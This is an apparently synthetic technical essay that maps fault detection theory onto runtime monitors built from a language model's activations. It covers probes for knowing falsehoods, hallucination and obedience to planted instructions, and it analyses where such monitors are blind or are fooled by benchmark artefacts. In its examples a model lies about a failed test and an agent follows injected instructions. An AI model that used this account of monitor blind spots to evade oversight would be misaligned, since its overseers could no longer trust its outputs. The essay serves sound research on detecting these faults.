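# Designing runtime monitors from a language model's internal signals with fault detection theory

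## What fault detection theory offers and what a language model lets us measure

Fault detection is the branch of control engineering that uses the signals a machine already produces to detect when something in it has gone wrong. Engineers use it in aircraft, chemical and nuclear plants, gas turbines, industrial robots and cars. Diagnosis can account for more than half of the software that manages a car engine, according to *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes* (Nyberg and Frisk, 2020).

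A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can fail in ways that an engine cannot. It may output a statement that it internally represents as false (deception), produce fluent text that is made up (hallucination), or mishandle material the user supplied, by relying on its training instead of a document or by following an instruction hidden in the document (context misuse). As the model generates text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which whoever runs it can read. A runtime monitor is a program that reads such signals during generation and raises an alarm when they indicate a fault.

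Control engineers have studied fault detection for half a century. Their theory separates questions that a designer could easily confuse, such as what counts as a fault, which signal should reveal it, and how large that signal must grow before anyone acts. For some systems, it also includes theorems about when faults can be detected. How much of the theory applies to language models depends on its assumptions.

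### The control set-up

Nyberg and Frisk define a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from acceptable behaviour. They based this definition on one that a committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control suggested in 1994. A disturbance is an unknown and uncontrolled input, such as turbulence acting on an aircraft. Fault detection is difficult largely because both faults and disturbances change the instrument readings, and a detector must respond to faults while ignoring disturbances.

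For linear systems, in which the effects of separate causes simply add up, Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, puts the whole situation into one equation:

y = G_u·u + G_d·d + G_f·f + G_w·w

Here y stands for the measured outputs, u for the control inputs the operator chooses, d for disturbances, f for faults and w for noise. Each G describes how one kind of input affects the outputs over time. The engineer knows y and u, and knows the four Gs from design work or experiment. The values of d, f and w are unknown, except that f is zero while the machine is healthy.

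Detection then has two stages. *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) calls them residual generation and decision making. The residual generator uses y and u to compute a residual r, which should stay near zero in healthy operation, regardless of the controls and disturbances, and move clearly away from zero after a fault. The decision rule raises an alarm when the size of r exceeds a threshold τ. Chow and Willsky argue that robustness has to come from residual generation.

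An alarm alone does not identify the faulty component. Isolation does this, usually with several residuals that respond to different sets of faults. During recovery, the system then switches the component off, changes to a spare, or continues in a reduced mode, for instance by replacing a failed sensor's reading with an estimate calculated from the other sensors.

Fault detection requires some expectation to compare measurements with. The oldest method checks each signal against fixed limits. Aircraft builders fit three copies of a critical sensor, so that the system can disregard one that disagrees with the other two. Analytical redundancy replaces the extra hardware with calculation. Nyberg and Frisk give an example common in production cars. The engine computer looks up how much air should be flowing into the cylinders at the current manifold pressure and engine speed, and compares that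 figure with the air-flow sensor's reading. A large gap means that the pressure, speed or air-flow sensor has failed, or that air is leaking.

### A parity relation between two sensors

The smallest example needs only two sensors and some school algebra. Both measure the same unknown quantity x, the second on a doubled scale, and the first may develop an error f:

y₁ = x + f

y₂ = 2x

Doubling the first reading and subtracting the second gives the residual

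r = 2y₁ − y₂ = 2x + 2f − 2x = 2f

The unknown x has cancelled. With x = 3 and no fault, the sensors show 3 and 6, and r = 0. If x jumps to 50, they show 50 and 100, and r is still 0. If x is 3 but the first sensor has an error of 0.5, the readings are 3.5 and 6, and r = 1, even though 3.5 would look ordinary on its own. Engineers use the term parity relation for an equation, like 2y₁ − y₂ = 0, that holds whenever the system has no fault.

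Parity relations can also link readings taken at different times. Nyberg and Frisk consider a device whose output is its input multiplied by an unknown constant, y = θu. We can't test the device with one pair of readings, because some θ will always fit. But two pairs must satisfy y(t₂)·u(t₁) − y(t₁)·u(t₂) = 0, which we can check without knowing θ.

The two-sensor example also shows what no residual can do. Suppose that errors strike both sensors at once, adding 1 to the first reading and 2 to the second. The residual stays at zero, because the readings are exactly those that a change in x would have produced. Varga states the general rule as a theorem. In the absence of noise, a linear system allows detection of every fault if and only if, for each fault,

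rank[G_d G_f] > rank G_d

where G_f is the part of the model belonging to that fault and rank counts independent directions. In other words, the fault must push the measurements in a direction that no combination of disturbances could imitate. In the example x plays the part of the disturbance and moves the readings along (1, 2), while f moves them along (1, 0), so the fault is detectable. The condition normally holds when there are more measurements than disturbances.

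Real sensors are noisy. If each reading carries a small random error, the residual becomes

r = 2f + 2w₁ − w₂

and it is almost never exactly zero. A threshold of zero works only in the noise-free ideal, as Varga (2018), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, points out. Let the two errors be independent, bell-shaped and of standard deviation σ. The residual of a healthy system then has standard deviation √5·σ, or about 2.24σ. A threshold three times as large, at 6.7σ, produces a false alarm on roughly one reading in 370. With that threshold a fault must reach about 3.4σ before the detector catches it even half the time. Lowering the threshold catches smaller faults and raises more false alarms, and no setting escapes the trade.

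*A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, by Bueno, Chow and colleagues, is an early study of this trade-off that used a simplified model of the pitching motion of an F-8 jet. Raising the detection threshold from 5 to 14 cut the calculated false-alarm probability from 8.2 percent to 0.09 percent. A higher threshold hardly affected the detection of large failures, but it delayed the detection of small ones and sometimes prevented it. In simulations without any failure, the threshold of 5 produced 10 to 15 distinct false alarms per hundred time steps, depending on the type of failure the detector was looking for, so the calculated rate was worth checking against simulation even though the aircraft's equations were available. Each count came from two short runs, and Bueno and colleagues expected more data to narrow the gap.

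### From flight control to trained classifiers

Research on model-based diagnosis began in the early 1970s, once computers could do the arithmetic while a machine was running, and aerospace and chemical plants were among the first applications. During the F-8 project, Alan Willsky of MIT reviewed the existing methods in *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975; published in *Automatica* in 1976), which covers methods ranging from filters built to react to particular failures to statistical tests on a filter's prediction errors. James Potter and Suman defined parity equations in 1977 for sensors compared at a single instant, and Chow and Willsky extended the idea to dynamic systems in 1984. Observer-based methods run a simulation alongside the machine, keep correcting it with measurements, and use the remaining prediction error as the residual. The two approaches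 are closely related, as Nyberg showed in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis* (1997) by proving that every linear residual generator that removes disturbances completely has a parity function at its core. In 2019 Varga called the theory essentially complete for linear systems whose equations do not change over time.

When a system's equations are hard to obtain, engineers train classifiers on recordings from healthy and faulty gearboxes, bearings or turbines. Of the fault detection methods, these data-driven ones are the most similar to the monitors that researchers build for language models, but they lack the guarantees that exact equations provide. A recent survey, *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, covers both data-driven and model-based methods.

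### Activations and the linear probe

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds two contributions to it. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result at each token's position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, a name unrelated to the residuals of fault detection. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

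Activations are the intermediate vectors a model computes as it processes text. Mistral-7B, a small open model with about seven billion weights, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so the residual stream alone produces about 131,000 numbers per token. Reading them takes little extra computation because the model has to compute them anyway. A monitor that multiplies one such vector by a fixed list of weights adds about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 14 billion for the model itself. Storing all of these numbers is more demanding, since a thousand-token reply would fill about 260 megabytes at two bytes per number. The monitor also needs access to the running model, which a customer who only sends text to a company's servers does not have.

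The simplest instrument for reading activations is the linear probe, a small classifier. It multiplies each number h in the vector by a weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the total z through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_n·h_n + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a toy vector (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) with weights (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −1, the total z is 0.5 and p is about 0.62. The designer trains the probe on many activations that people have labelled, for example as honest or deceptive, adjusting w and b until p is high for one group and low for the other. Because the sigmoid always increases with z, a threshold on p is equivalent to a threshold on z.

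The parity residual 2y₁ − y₂ is also a weighted sum, with weights 2 and −1. These weights come from equations and cancel x whatever its value. Because a probe's weights are fitted to training examples, they cancel a disturbance only to the extent that it varied independently of the labels in those examples.

### How far the correspondence goes

| Control engineering | Language model | Where the match fails |
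|---|---|---|
| System under watch | The model while it generates | Its equations do not separate good replies from bad |
| Control inputs u | Prompts, instructions, supplied documents | Some of the text may come from strangers |
| Measured outputs y | Activations and generated text | Single activations have no fixed physical meaning |
| Disturbances d | Changes of topic, language, length | Nobody has a full list, or a model of their effects |
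| Noise w | Random choice of tokens, unexplained variation | The reading of an activation is itself exact |
| Fault f | Deception, hallucination, context misuse | People define it by meaning; it has no input of its own |
| Residual r | Probe score, or distance from ordinary activations | It comes from examples, so it may respond to harmless changes |
| Threshold τ | Cut-off on the score | The designer has no noise model from which to calculate it |
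| Isolation | Several probes, one for each fault | A probe for one fault may respond to another |
| Recovery | A second check, a refusal, a new attempt | There is seldom an independent spare to switch to |

The row on equations needs some care. In one sense, engineers know a language model better than any aircraft, because anyone with the weights can recompute every activation. But the equations they use hold equally well for honest and dishonest text. A check that each layer's output equals its input plus the two contributions would return zero throughout an invented court case, and would return a nonzero value only if a chip had miscalculated. A monitor needs a relation that honest text satisfies and dishonest text breaks, and nobody has derived one. Designers use statistics instead, such as how far an activation lies from those of ordinary text.

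Another difficulty is that the same output can be a fault in one context and acceptable in another. The sentence "The meeting is on Tuesday" is a lie if the model has read a calendar that shows Wednesday and registered the fact, an innocent mistake if the calendar was wrong, and harmless in a short story. In Varga's equation, a fault enters through its own term, with its own G_f. A language model has no such term, so a designer cannot work out the rank condition and has to measure detectability on labelled cases instead. Those labels depend on human judgements about what the model believed and what its instructions allowed.

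The instruments also differ. A pressure gauge is built to respond to pressure, and a technician can calibrate it against a known pressure. A deception probe relies on a direction in which the deceptive activations differed from the honest ones in one collection of examples. If the deceptive examples were also longer, or mostly about money, the probe may be detecting length or money instead. Nobody knows how many disturbances there are, so we can't be sure that a model's thousands of activations outnumber them. Varga's theorem also concerns linear systems, and a transformer is nonlinear.

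A language model is in some respects easier to diagnose than a physical machine. Its activations carry no sensor error, and an engineer can replay the same input as often as necessary. Nyberg and Frisk warn that deliberately breaking a machine to study the result is often impossible or too dangerous, but a researcher can easily induce a fault in a language model by instructing it to lie. However, an instructed lie may look different in the activations from one the model produces without being told to.

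### Who has made the comparison

Two recent papers explicitly connect control theory and AI safety, at very different levels of detail. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) covers data-based AI in general, but focuses mainly on physical systems such as vehicles. They argue that control methods cannot transfer directly because these methods rely on explicit mathematical descriptions, while a neural network's description is implicit in its learned weights. They propose a programme called data control, which first defines stability, robustness and sensitivity in general terms and leaves later work to make the definitions specific to each class of AI system. This gives someone building a monitor a vocabulary and a warning that control theory's guarantees may not carry over, but they still have to design the residual and the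 threshold.

In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) names fault detection and isolation as the nearest established engineering concept and asks whether a language model's error can be detected before the model commits to it, and then corrected. The proposed detector tracks how the model's hidden states change from token to token and looks for a spike before a wrong answer. Of the three instruction-following models that Ruddell could test for this, two gave no warning. The third, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, showed a spike 57 tokens ahead when it always chose the most probable next token. When tokens were sampled randomly, the lead time stayed about the same, but the detection rate fell from 100 to 34 percent. In another experiment, the strength of the spike differed 52-fold between Phi-3 and Mistral and barely changed with light additional training.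 Ruddell concludes that pretraining determines the signal.

The evidence is thin for so broad a conclusion. It comes from three small models, and Ruddell supplies the detector's formulas and thresholds only on request. The argument also has a gap. Nyberg distinguishes a fault that is detectable in a given residual from one that is detectable in the system, meaning that some residual would reveal it. Ruddell's experiments concern detectability in a given residual. But the claim that intervention before the model acts is "architecturally impossible" for the silent models, however sophisticated the monitor, requires that no residual could reveal the error. Ruddell also cites Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), who extracted signs of correctness from hidden states and attention patterns during generation, and takes the silent models to have weaker signs of this kind. That may be right, but the detector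 could also give a flat reading because its residual was poorly chosen, and a better one could have caught the error.

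## Defining the fault and checking that activations can reveal it

A better residual might have caught the errors in Ruddell's silent models, depending partly on what those errors were. An engine designer can use the drawings to list possible faults, such as a stuck valve, a drifting sensor or a leaking hose. The designer of a language-model monitor has no such drawings, so they need a rule that sorts example outputs into faulty and fault-free.

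### Deception as a knowing falsehood

Deception normally implies intent, which is hard to establish in a model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, therefore use a narrower fault, the knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model makes while believing it false. A transcript contains one if the model's final response asserts some statement s for which

Bel_M(¬s | C)

Here M is the model, C is everything that comes before the response, and the formula means "M believes, given C, that s is false". Whether s is actually false does not matter. If a model believes that a meeting is on Wednesday and answers "Tuesday", it has produced a knowing falsehood even if the meeting is on Tuesday.

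The hard part is establishing what the model believes, for which Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence. The first is clear evidence in the context, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed. The second comes from neutral questioning, when the model gives one answer under pressure but reliably gives the opposite answer once the pressure is removed. The third comes from training. They count a fact as believed if the model could only have predicted its training text well by absorbing that fact, which is true of famous facts for practically any competent model.

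They call a falsehood contextual when the transcript contains the evidence of what the model believes, and introspective otherwise. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to label, because anyone can check them and the label is the same for every model. Labeling an introspective falsehood requires knowledge of the particular model. In one of their experiments, two models both deny having a certain hidden goal, and the denial is a lie from one and true from the other.

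Their training set of 163,016 transcripts therefore consists of contextual falsehoods, including some that rest on famous facts. About three quarters of it comes from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the first answer and the reply may be honest or deceptive, so "Yes" appears under both labels. They estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels are wrong, treating the judgements of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as correct. This estimate measures how well two applications of a similar definition agree, not whether the definition captures belief.

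Neutral questioning has its own weakness, because it can count a sincere change of mind as deception. One test used only multiple-choice questions for which the model chose the same letter ten times out of ten. The model then received a hint from an answer key, and a switch to the hinted answer counted as deceptive. But an answer key is a good reason to change one's mind, so some of those switches may have been sincere.

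The definition also leaves out much of what people call deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts any output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs, whatever the model believes. This includes omissions and true statements that mislead. An assistant that mentions a fund's one good year and leaves out nine bad ones has stated no falsehood, so a monitor for knowing falsehoods is not designed to catch it. Existing tests would seldom expose this gap. All 50 benchmarks in the paper's survey test fabrication, but only nine test omission and only three touch on misleading truths. But the broad definition also makes an invented citation deceptive even when the model does not know it is invented, so a designer who wants separate alarms for deception and hallucination needs the narrow definition.

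### Two meanings of hallucination

Researchers first used "hallucination" for text that a source document does not support, and later also for text that is factually false. If a summary adds a correct date that the article never mentions, the date is a hallucination only in the first sense, while a mistaken date copied from the article is one only in the second sense.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) show how much the definition of the fault can matter. They tested probes on RAGTruth, a collection of responses written from supplied documents, in which people have marked the unsupported passages. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random faulty case scores above a random fault-free one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on 15,090 responses labelled for support reached 0.879 to 0.894. Probes trained on whether answers were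 correct, with no document present, reached only 0.642 to 0.723, although they had up to 28 times as many examples. The two sets of probes also differed in numerical precision and size. Comparing only probes of the same size shrinks the gap to between 0.08 and 0.21.

A designer must also decide whether "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" is a hallucination when the right answer is 1915. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, say no, because the reader has been warned. They sort wrong answers by asking the question again in other words, with varied instructions and sampling settings:

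- If any version gets the correct answer, the error is a semantic illusion.
- If no version does, but the model expresses uncertainty in at least one, they label it uncertainty, which is not a hallucination.
- If every version gets a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation.

Labels based on about ten paraphrases largely agree with those based on thirty (Cohen's kappa is about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Adding paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the confabulation rate is an upper limit on how often the model lacks usable knowledge. A confabulation could also be mislabeled as a semantic illusion. For the typical semantic illusion, only 17 percent of paraphrases got the right answer from a Gemma model and 13 percent from a Llama model, and lucky guesses could produce such rates where only a few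 answers are plausible.

Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods and found that the detectors among them flagged expressed uncertainty more readily than confident errors. A detector can therefore score well overall by catching answers whose wording already warns the user.

### Two directions of context misuse

A model can give a supplied document too little weight by answering from memory, or too much by obeying an instruction hidden in the document. A single score for dependence on the document would fall in the first case and might rise in the second, so the designer needs to define each fault separately.

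Obedience to hidden instructions is the easier fault to label. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses AgentDojo, a test environment where an AI agent uses tools and an attacker has planted instructions in their output. The label is positive if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. An agent that reads the planted text but continues with its own task is fault-free.

Labelling neglected evidence takes more care because, when the document and the model's memory agree, a correct answer does not show which one the model used. The examples must therefore use documents that conflict with the model's memory. RAGTruth's labels mark text that the document does not support, but not whether the model drew on memory, misread the passage or made something up.

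### Faults that no rule can detect

In the two-sensor example, errors of 1 and 2 cancelled exactly and left the residual at zero. Probability gives a more general version of the same limit. Let P₀ be the distribution of the measured signals in fault-free cases and P₁ their distribution in faulty ones. Then every alarm rule satisfies

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

The detection rate is the share of faulty cases that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of fault-free cases that raise one. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same set of readings. If the two distributions are identical, TV is zero, and no classifier does better than an alarm that goes off at random.

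A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has processed. If a label can change while the weights and text stay the same, activations cannot reveal the change. Suppose a town's mayor resigned this morning. Asked who the mayor is, a model trained last year gives the same name as yesterday, with the same activations, but the answer is now wrong. The table applies this test to each fault.

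| Fault | What settles the label | Can all activations be the same with and without the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual falsehood | The transcript | No |
| Introspective falsehood | The transcript and the model's beliefs | No, if the weights and the text fix those beliefs |
| Text the source does not support | The document and the response | No |
| Text false in the world | The response and the world | Yes, if the world changes and the model does not |
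| Evidence ignored in favour of memory | The document, the response and how the model arrived at it | No |
| Hidden instruction obeyed | What the agent does next | Yes, until the agent has acted |

A "no" means only that detection is possible in principle. The last row matters in practice because a monitor meant to prevent an action has to read the activations before the action happens. Gao ran each AgentDojo case up to ten times with random sampling, and in 31 of the 82 cases that could be scored, some attempts were safe and others were not. If a safe attempt and an unsafe one have the same text up to the point where the monitor reads the activations, no monitor can tell them apart at that point.

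### Errors without an internal warning

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that ordinary errors can look normal inside a model. The study tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may answer "Chicago" because Obama's name and the city often occur together. The same association gives the correct answer when the prompt asks where Obama studied.

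To find errors of this kind, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how far its prediction shifted. They called an error associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated if it was not. On LLaMA, detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and that the model recalls a false association in much the same way as a fact.

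An overall AUROC would hide how poorly a detector does on associated errors. LLaMA made 7,381 unassociated errors and 1,406 associated ones, and the AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two types, weighted by those counts. A detector in the middle of both ranges would score about 0.85 overall but be close to useless on the associated errors, which are one in six. Associated errors were about 1% of all errors for the least-known subjects but nearly 30% for the best-known, which people are likely to ask about most.

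Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the method selects errors that rely on the subject's name as heavily as correct answers do. But Cheang and colleagues point out that they found the same pattern when they disturbed other parts of the computation, which played no role in the labelling. They also trained the models to refuse when they would otherwise be wrong, while keeping their correct answers. This worked for 82 percent of unassociated errors and 33 percent of associated ones. A badly chosen probe is less likely to explain this result, because training can use any activation in the model. Since the models did learn to refuse in some associated cases, their activations may still contain some trace of the error.

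Ruddell's silent failures are weaker evidence because a misleading prompt produced the errors. In the main example, the model starts with 8, doubles it, subtracts 4, and multiplies by the number of steps taken so far. The expected answer is 36, but the misleading prompt redefines "step", and both Phi-3 and the instruction-following Mistral answered 48. Ruddell's measure of change in the hidden states was 1,582 for Phi-3 with an accurate prompt and 2,806 with the misleading one, while Mistral's stayed flat at 739. But a model that accepts the prompt's definition of a step has followed its instructions, so its activations may contain no conflict to detect. The Mistral result also rests on a single trial, since the fifty repeated runs used a different version of the model, without instruction training.

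### The argument that activations add no information

A short argument seems to make activations redundant. Let O be all the text available when the monitor acts, A the activations and Y the presence of a fault. Since the model computes its activations from the text, A = f_θ(O), where θ stands for the weights. Gao states the consequence as a proposition:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

Once we know the text, the activations add no information about the fault. This is because any alarm rule h that uses activations is also a rule that uses text, h(f_θ(O)), which we can compute by running the text through a copy of the model and applying h to the resulting activations.

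The proposition is correct, but it assumes a monitor that can compute any function of the text, including f_θ. A text monitor is usually another language model that receives only the first model's input and output text. It does not have the first model's weights, and it may also lack the system prompt or the hidden reasoning, which O has to include. The two models with the same denial have different labels because their weights differ, so a monitor that receives only the text cannot distinguish them.

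Even with the weights, a real detector has limited data and computing time, so activations can save it work, just as a list of a large number's prime factors saves work even though the digits determine them. Gao measured how much activations help by adding them to text-based detectors, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5 percent. The detection rate rose from 38 to 64 percent for recognising high-stakes requests, and from 61 to 72 percent for predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. On AgentDojo there was no gain. Text alone detected two of 38 faulty cases, and text and activations together detected one.

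These results are less favourable to activations than they look. The largest gain came against the weakest text detector, which used only the wording of the request, whereas the other two also used forecasts from a 14-billion-weight language model. Only one of the three tasks, AgentDojo, concerns a fault in the sense used here. The clearest advantage of activations was that they required little extra computation. Reading them slowed the agent by less than a tenth of a percent, while the forecasts required running a second model twice the agent's size.

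### Using another model's activations

If the text contains everything needed, a probe on another model that reads the text might work as well as one on the model that wrote it. Rathmayr and colleagues probe a separate observer model, which reads the document, the question and the finished response without generating any text. They average its activations over the response at one middle layer, reduce the average to 512 numbers, and apply a linear probe. Four such observers, with 3 to 14 billion weights, produced the AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 test responses by six other models.

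They then asked the same observers directly whether the response contained anything unsupported. They used the probability of "Yes" as the score, and the observers reached only 0.418 to 0.728. They tried just one prompt, without tuning it, so better wording might narrow the gap. A specialised text classifier reached 0.864, and averaging its score with that of the largest observer's probe gave 0.924, so the classifier and the probe evidently miss different cases.

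The pooled scores somewhat overstate how well the probes detect unsupported text. The six generators produced such text at rates from 9 to 56 percent, so a probe can raise its pooled score by recognising the style of a generator with a high rate. Within single generators, the best probe's AUROC averaged 0.857. Performance depended little on whether the training data included the generator being tested. When Rathmayr and colleagues retrained the probes without one generator's text and without any of the test documents, the average AUROC changed by only 0.003.

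Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, compared an observer with the generator on the harder task of finding the token where a hallucination begins. The generator was Mistral-7B, and the observer was SmolLM2, which is about a quarter of the size. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events. Random guessing would score 0.005.

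| Classifier applied to the activations | Mistral's own | SmolLM2's |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, one token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with rules for label order | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |

The observer scores higher than the generator with the more elaborate classifiers and lower with the simpler ones. With one random seed and only 57 hallucination onsets in the test set, these differences could easily be chance. The recurrent classifiers also use tokens that come after the one they are judging, so their scores measure detection in finished text rather than during generation. The experiment does suggest that a small observer is not drastically worse than the generator.

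A designer may therefore not need the generator's activations to detect unsupported text, which makes a monitor possible even for a model available only through a company's servers. The monitor does need a second model to read the text, which took 60 to 198 milliseconds per response on the hardware that Rathmayr and colleagues used. They did not probe any generator's own activations, so what is lost without them remains unknown. An observer might also detect errors that the generator's activations do not reveal. If it has learned that Obama was born in Honolulu, its activations could react to "Chicago" when the generator's do not, much as a second sensor exposes a fault in the first. Neither study tested this. An observer may be less suitable for detecting introspective falsehoods, because these are lies only in relation to what the generator believes, and an observer with different weights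 may not share that belief.

### When the benchmark creates the signal

A detector can also score well because of how the test was built. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detection methods on six datasets and up to twelve models. It reports that four of the datasets put prewritten correct and hallucinated answers in the prompt. A detector can then succeed by picking up differences in wording, whether or not the model internally represents an error.

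As a control, they scored only the word similarity between the two answers, without using activations. This reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular dataset. Their probe, which compares activations at four upper layers, reached 0.96, but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own responses. This drop is more convincing evidence than the control's score, because the formula printed for the control compares the two answers with each other. It gives one number per pair, so it is unclear how a single response gets its score.

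In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, where models wrote the responses freely, and they call it an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use activations. Rathmayr and colleagues contradict this with scores of 0.88 and above on the same collection. The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of training data. *PARALLAX* used 500 RAGTruth examples and kept a fifth for testing, which left about 400 to fit a probe with 49,164 inputs. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 examples, and still found that probes without some limit on their flexibility memorised the training set. Near-chance scores from so few examples therefore do not show that the signal is missing. The *PARALLAX* figures also conflict with one another, since the main results list one method at 0.78 on RAGTruth.

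The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 points to a wider problem with injected faults. When a researcher pastes in a wrong answer written by ChatGPT, the model under test reads an error it did not make, and its activations may reflect the unfamiliar wording. Deception research has the same difficulty, because models seldom lie unprompted. Hollinsworth and colleagues got models to lie using games, instructions, pressure and disreputable personas, and nearly all the models they probed were reading text that other models had written. Where a model had produced its own lies, they added examples from other sources so that a probe could not detect lies by authorship alone.

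A designer can test for such shortcuts by giving a detector only the suspected shortcut. Rathmayr and colleagues found that response length alone separated supported from unsupported responses with an AUROC of 0.664. When they compared only responses of similar length, the AUROC of their best probe fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its performance. The same check works for any harmless difference the designer can measure, such as topic, language or the identity of the writer.

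## Building a signal from departures from normal behaviour

Many of these shortcuts enter through the faulty examples, which someone has to write, provoke or label. A designer can instead collect only fault-free examples, model what activations look like in them, and measure how far each new case departs from that model. This method is the closest to classical residual generation, and it could also catch faults that nobody thought to collect.

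When control engineers lack exact equations, they can train a model on fault-free data and monitor the residual, which is the sensor's reading minus the model's prediction. Jung (2019), in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, built seven residuals from neural networks trained on a fault-free simulation of two connected water tanks. One network predicted the first tank's outflow from the known inflow. A simulated leak in that tank clearly changed this network's residual and one other. A third should have changed too but did not, possibly because its network was too inaccurate. Jung warns that such networks are valid only for operating conditions that the training data cover. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (Jung, 2020) applies the same idea to data from a real engine.

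Jung chose each network's inputs based on which quantities in the tanks depend on which. Designers of language-model monitors lack such knowledge about activations, so they mostly describe normal activations by their averages and how they vary together.

### The Mahalanobis distance

The standard measure of departure from such a description is the Mahalanobis distance D, whose square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

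Here x is the vector of activations, μ is its average over the fault-free examples, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly the activations vary together. The formula compares a departure from μ with the ordinary variation in the same direction.

Take two activations that both have an average of zero and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8, so that they usually rise and fall together. For a deviation (a, b), the formula becomes

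D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

The deviations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally long, but D² is 1.11 for the first and 10 for the second. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, D² has a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 9.21 in 1 percent of fault-free cases. A threshold of 9.21 therefore flags only (1, −1), in which one activation rises while the other falls.

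The same formula can also be written as

D² = (a − b)² / 0.4 + (a + b)² / 3.6

The difference a − b hardly varies in normal operation, so even a small change in it is a large departure from normal behaviour. It is an approximate parity relation, like 2y₁ − y₂ for the two sensors, but derived from data instead of equations.

Σ is hard to estimate for real activations. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but 200 examples can vary in at most 199 directions. The measured variance is zero in every other direction, so the formula would divide by zero. A common remedy is Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the measured matrix with one that has the same variance in every direction. Another is to ignore correlations and divide each number by its own standard deviation. This takes little compute, but it would give both deviations in the example the same D² of 2.

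The designer must also choose the expected value. An overall average is the simplest choice, but three recent monitors use a value more specific to each case.

### The supplied evidence as the expected value

If a model's answer rests on a document, its activations should be related to the document's content. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, build a residual on this assumption. They average the activations of eight informative answer tokens at a middle layer, which gives a vector V_act. A small separate text model turns the document into another vector, and a linear map converts that into a vector V_doc with as many numbers as V_act. The score is

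D = √[(V_act − V_doc)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (V_act − V_doc)]

This is a Mahalanobis distance that uses the evidence in place of the average μ. In one of their examples, the answer is always "Yes, the therapy reduces mortality" and the threshold is about 5.4.

| What the evidence reports | D |
|---|---|
| The therapy significantly reduced mortality | 3.2 |
| Researchers evaluated the therapy in 100 patients | 5.9 |
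| The therapy had no effect on mortality | 7.8 |
| Patients received a placebo | 8.5 |

Yu and colleagues count the alarm at 5.9 as a false positive. But the evidence does not support the answer, so the alarm was correct by their definition of the fault.

The evaluation covered five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on three question-answering datasets, each with 2,000 cases, half of them hallucinated. The AUROC ranged from 0.905 to 0.948. With Llama-3-8B on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, it was 0.942, and the check took 0.77 milliseconds. Asking GPT-4o whether the evidence supported the answer had an AUROC of 0.948 but took about 5.3 seconds. Incomplete evidence was harder to detect than contradictory evidence. For Qwen-2.5 on HotpotQA, where answers depend on several documents, the AUROC was 0.99 for contradictions and 0.84 for partial support.

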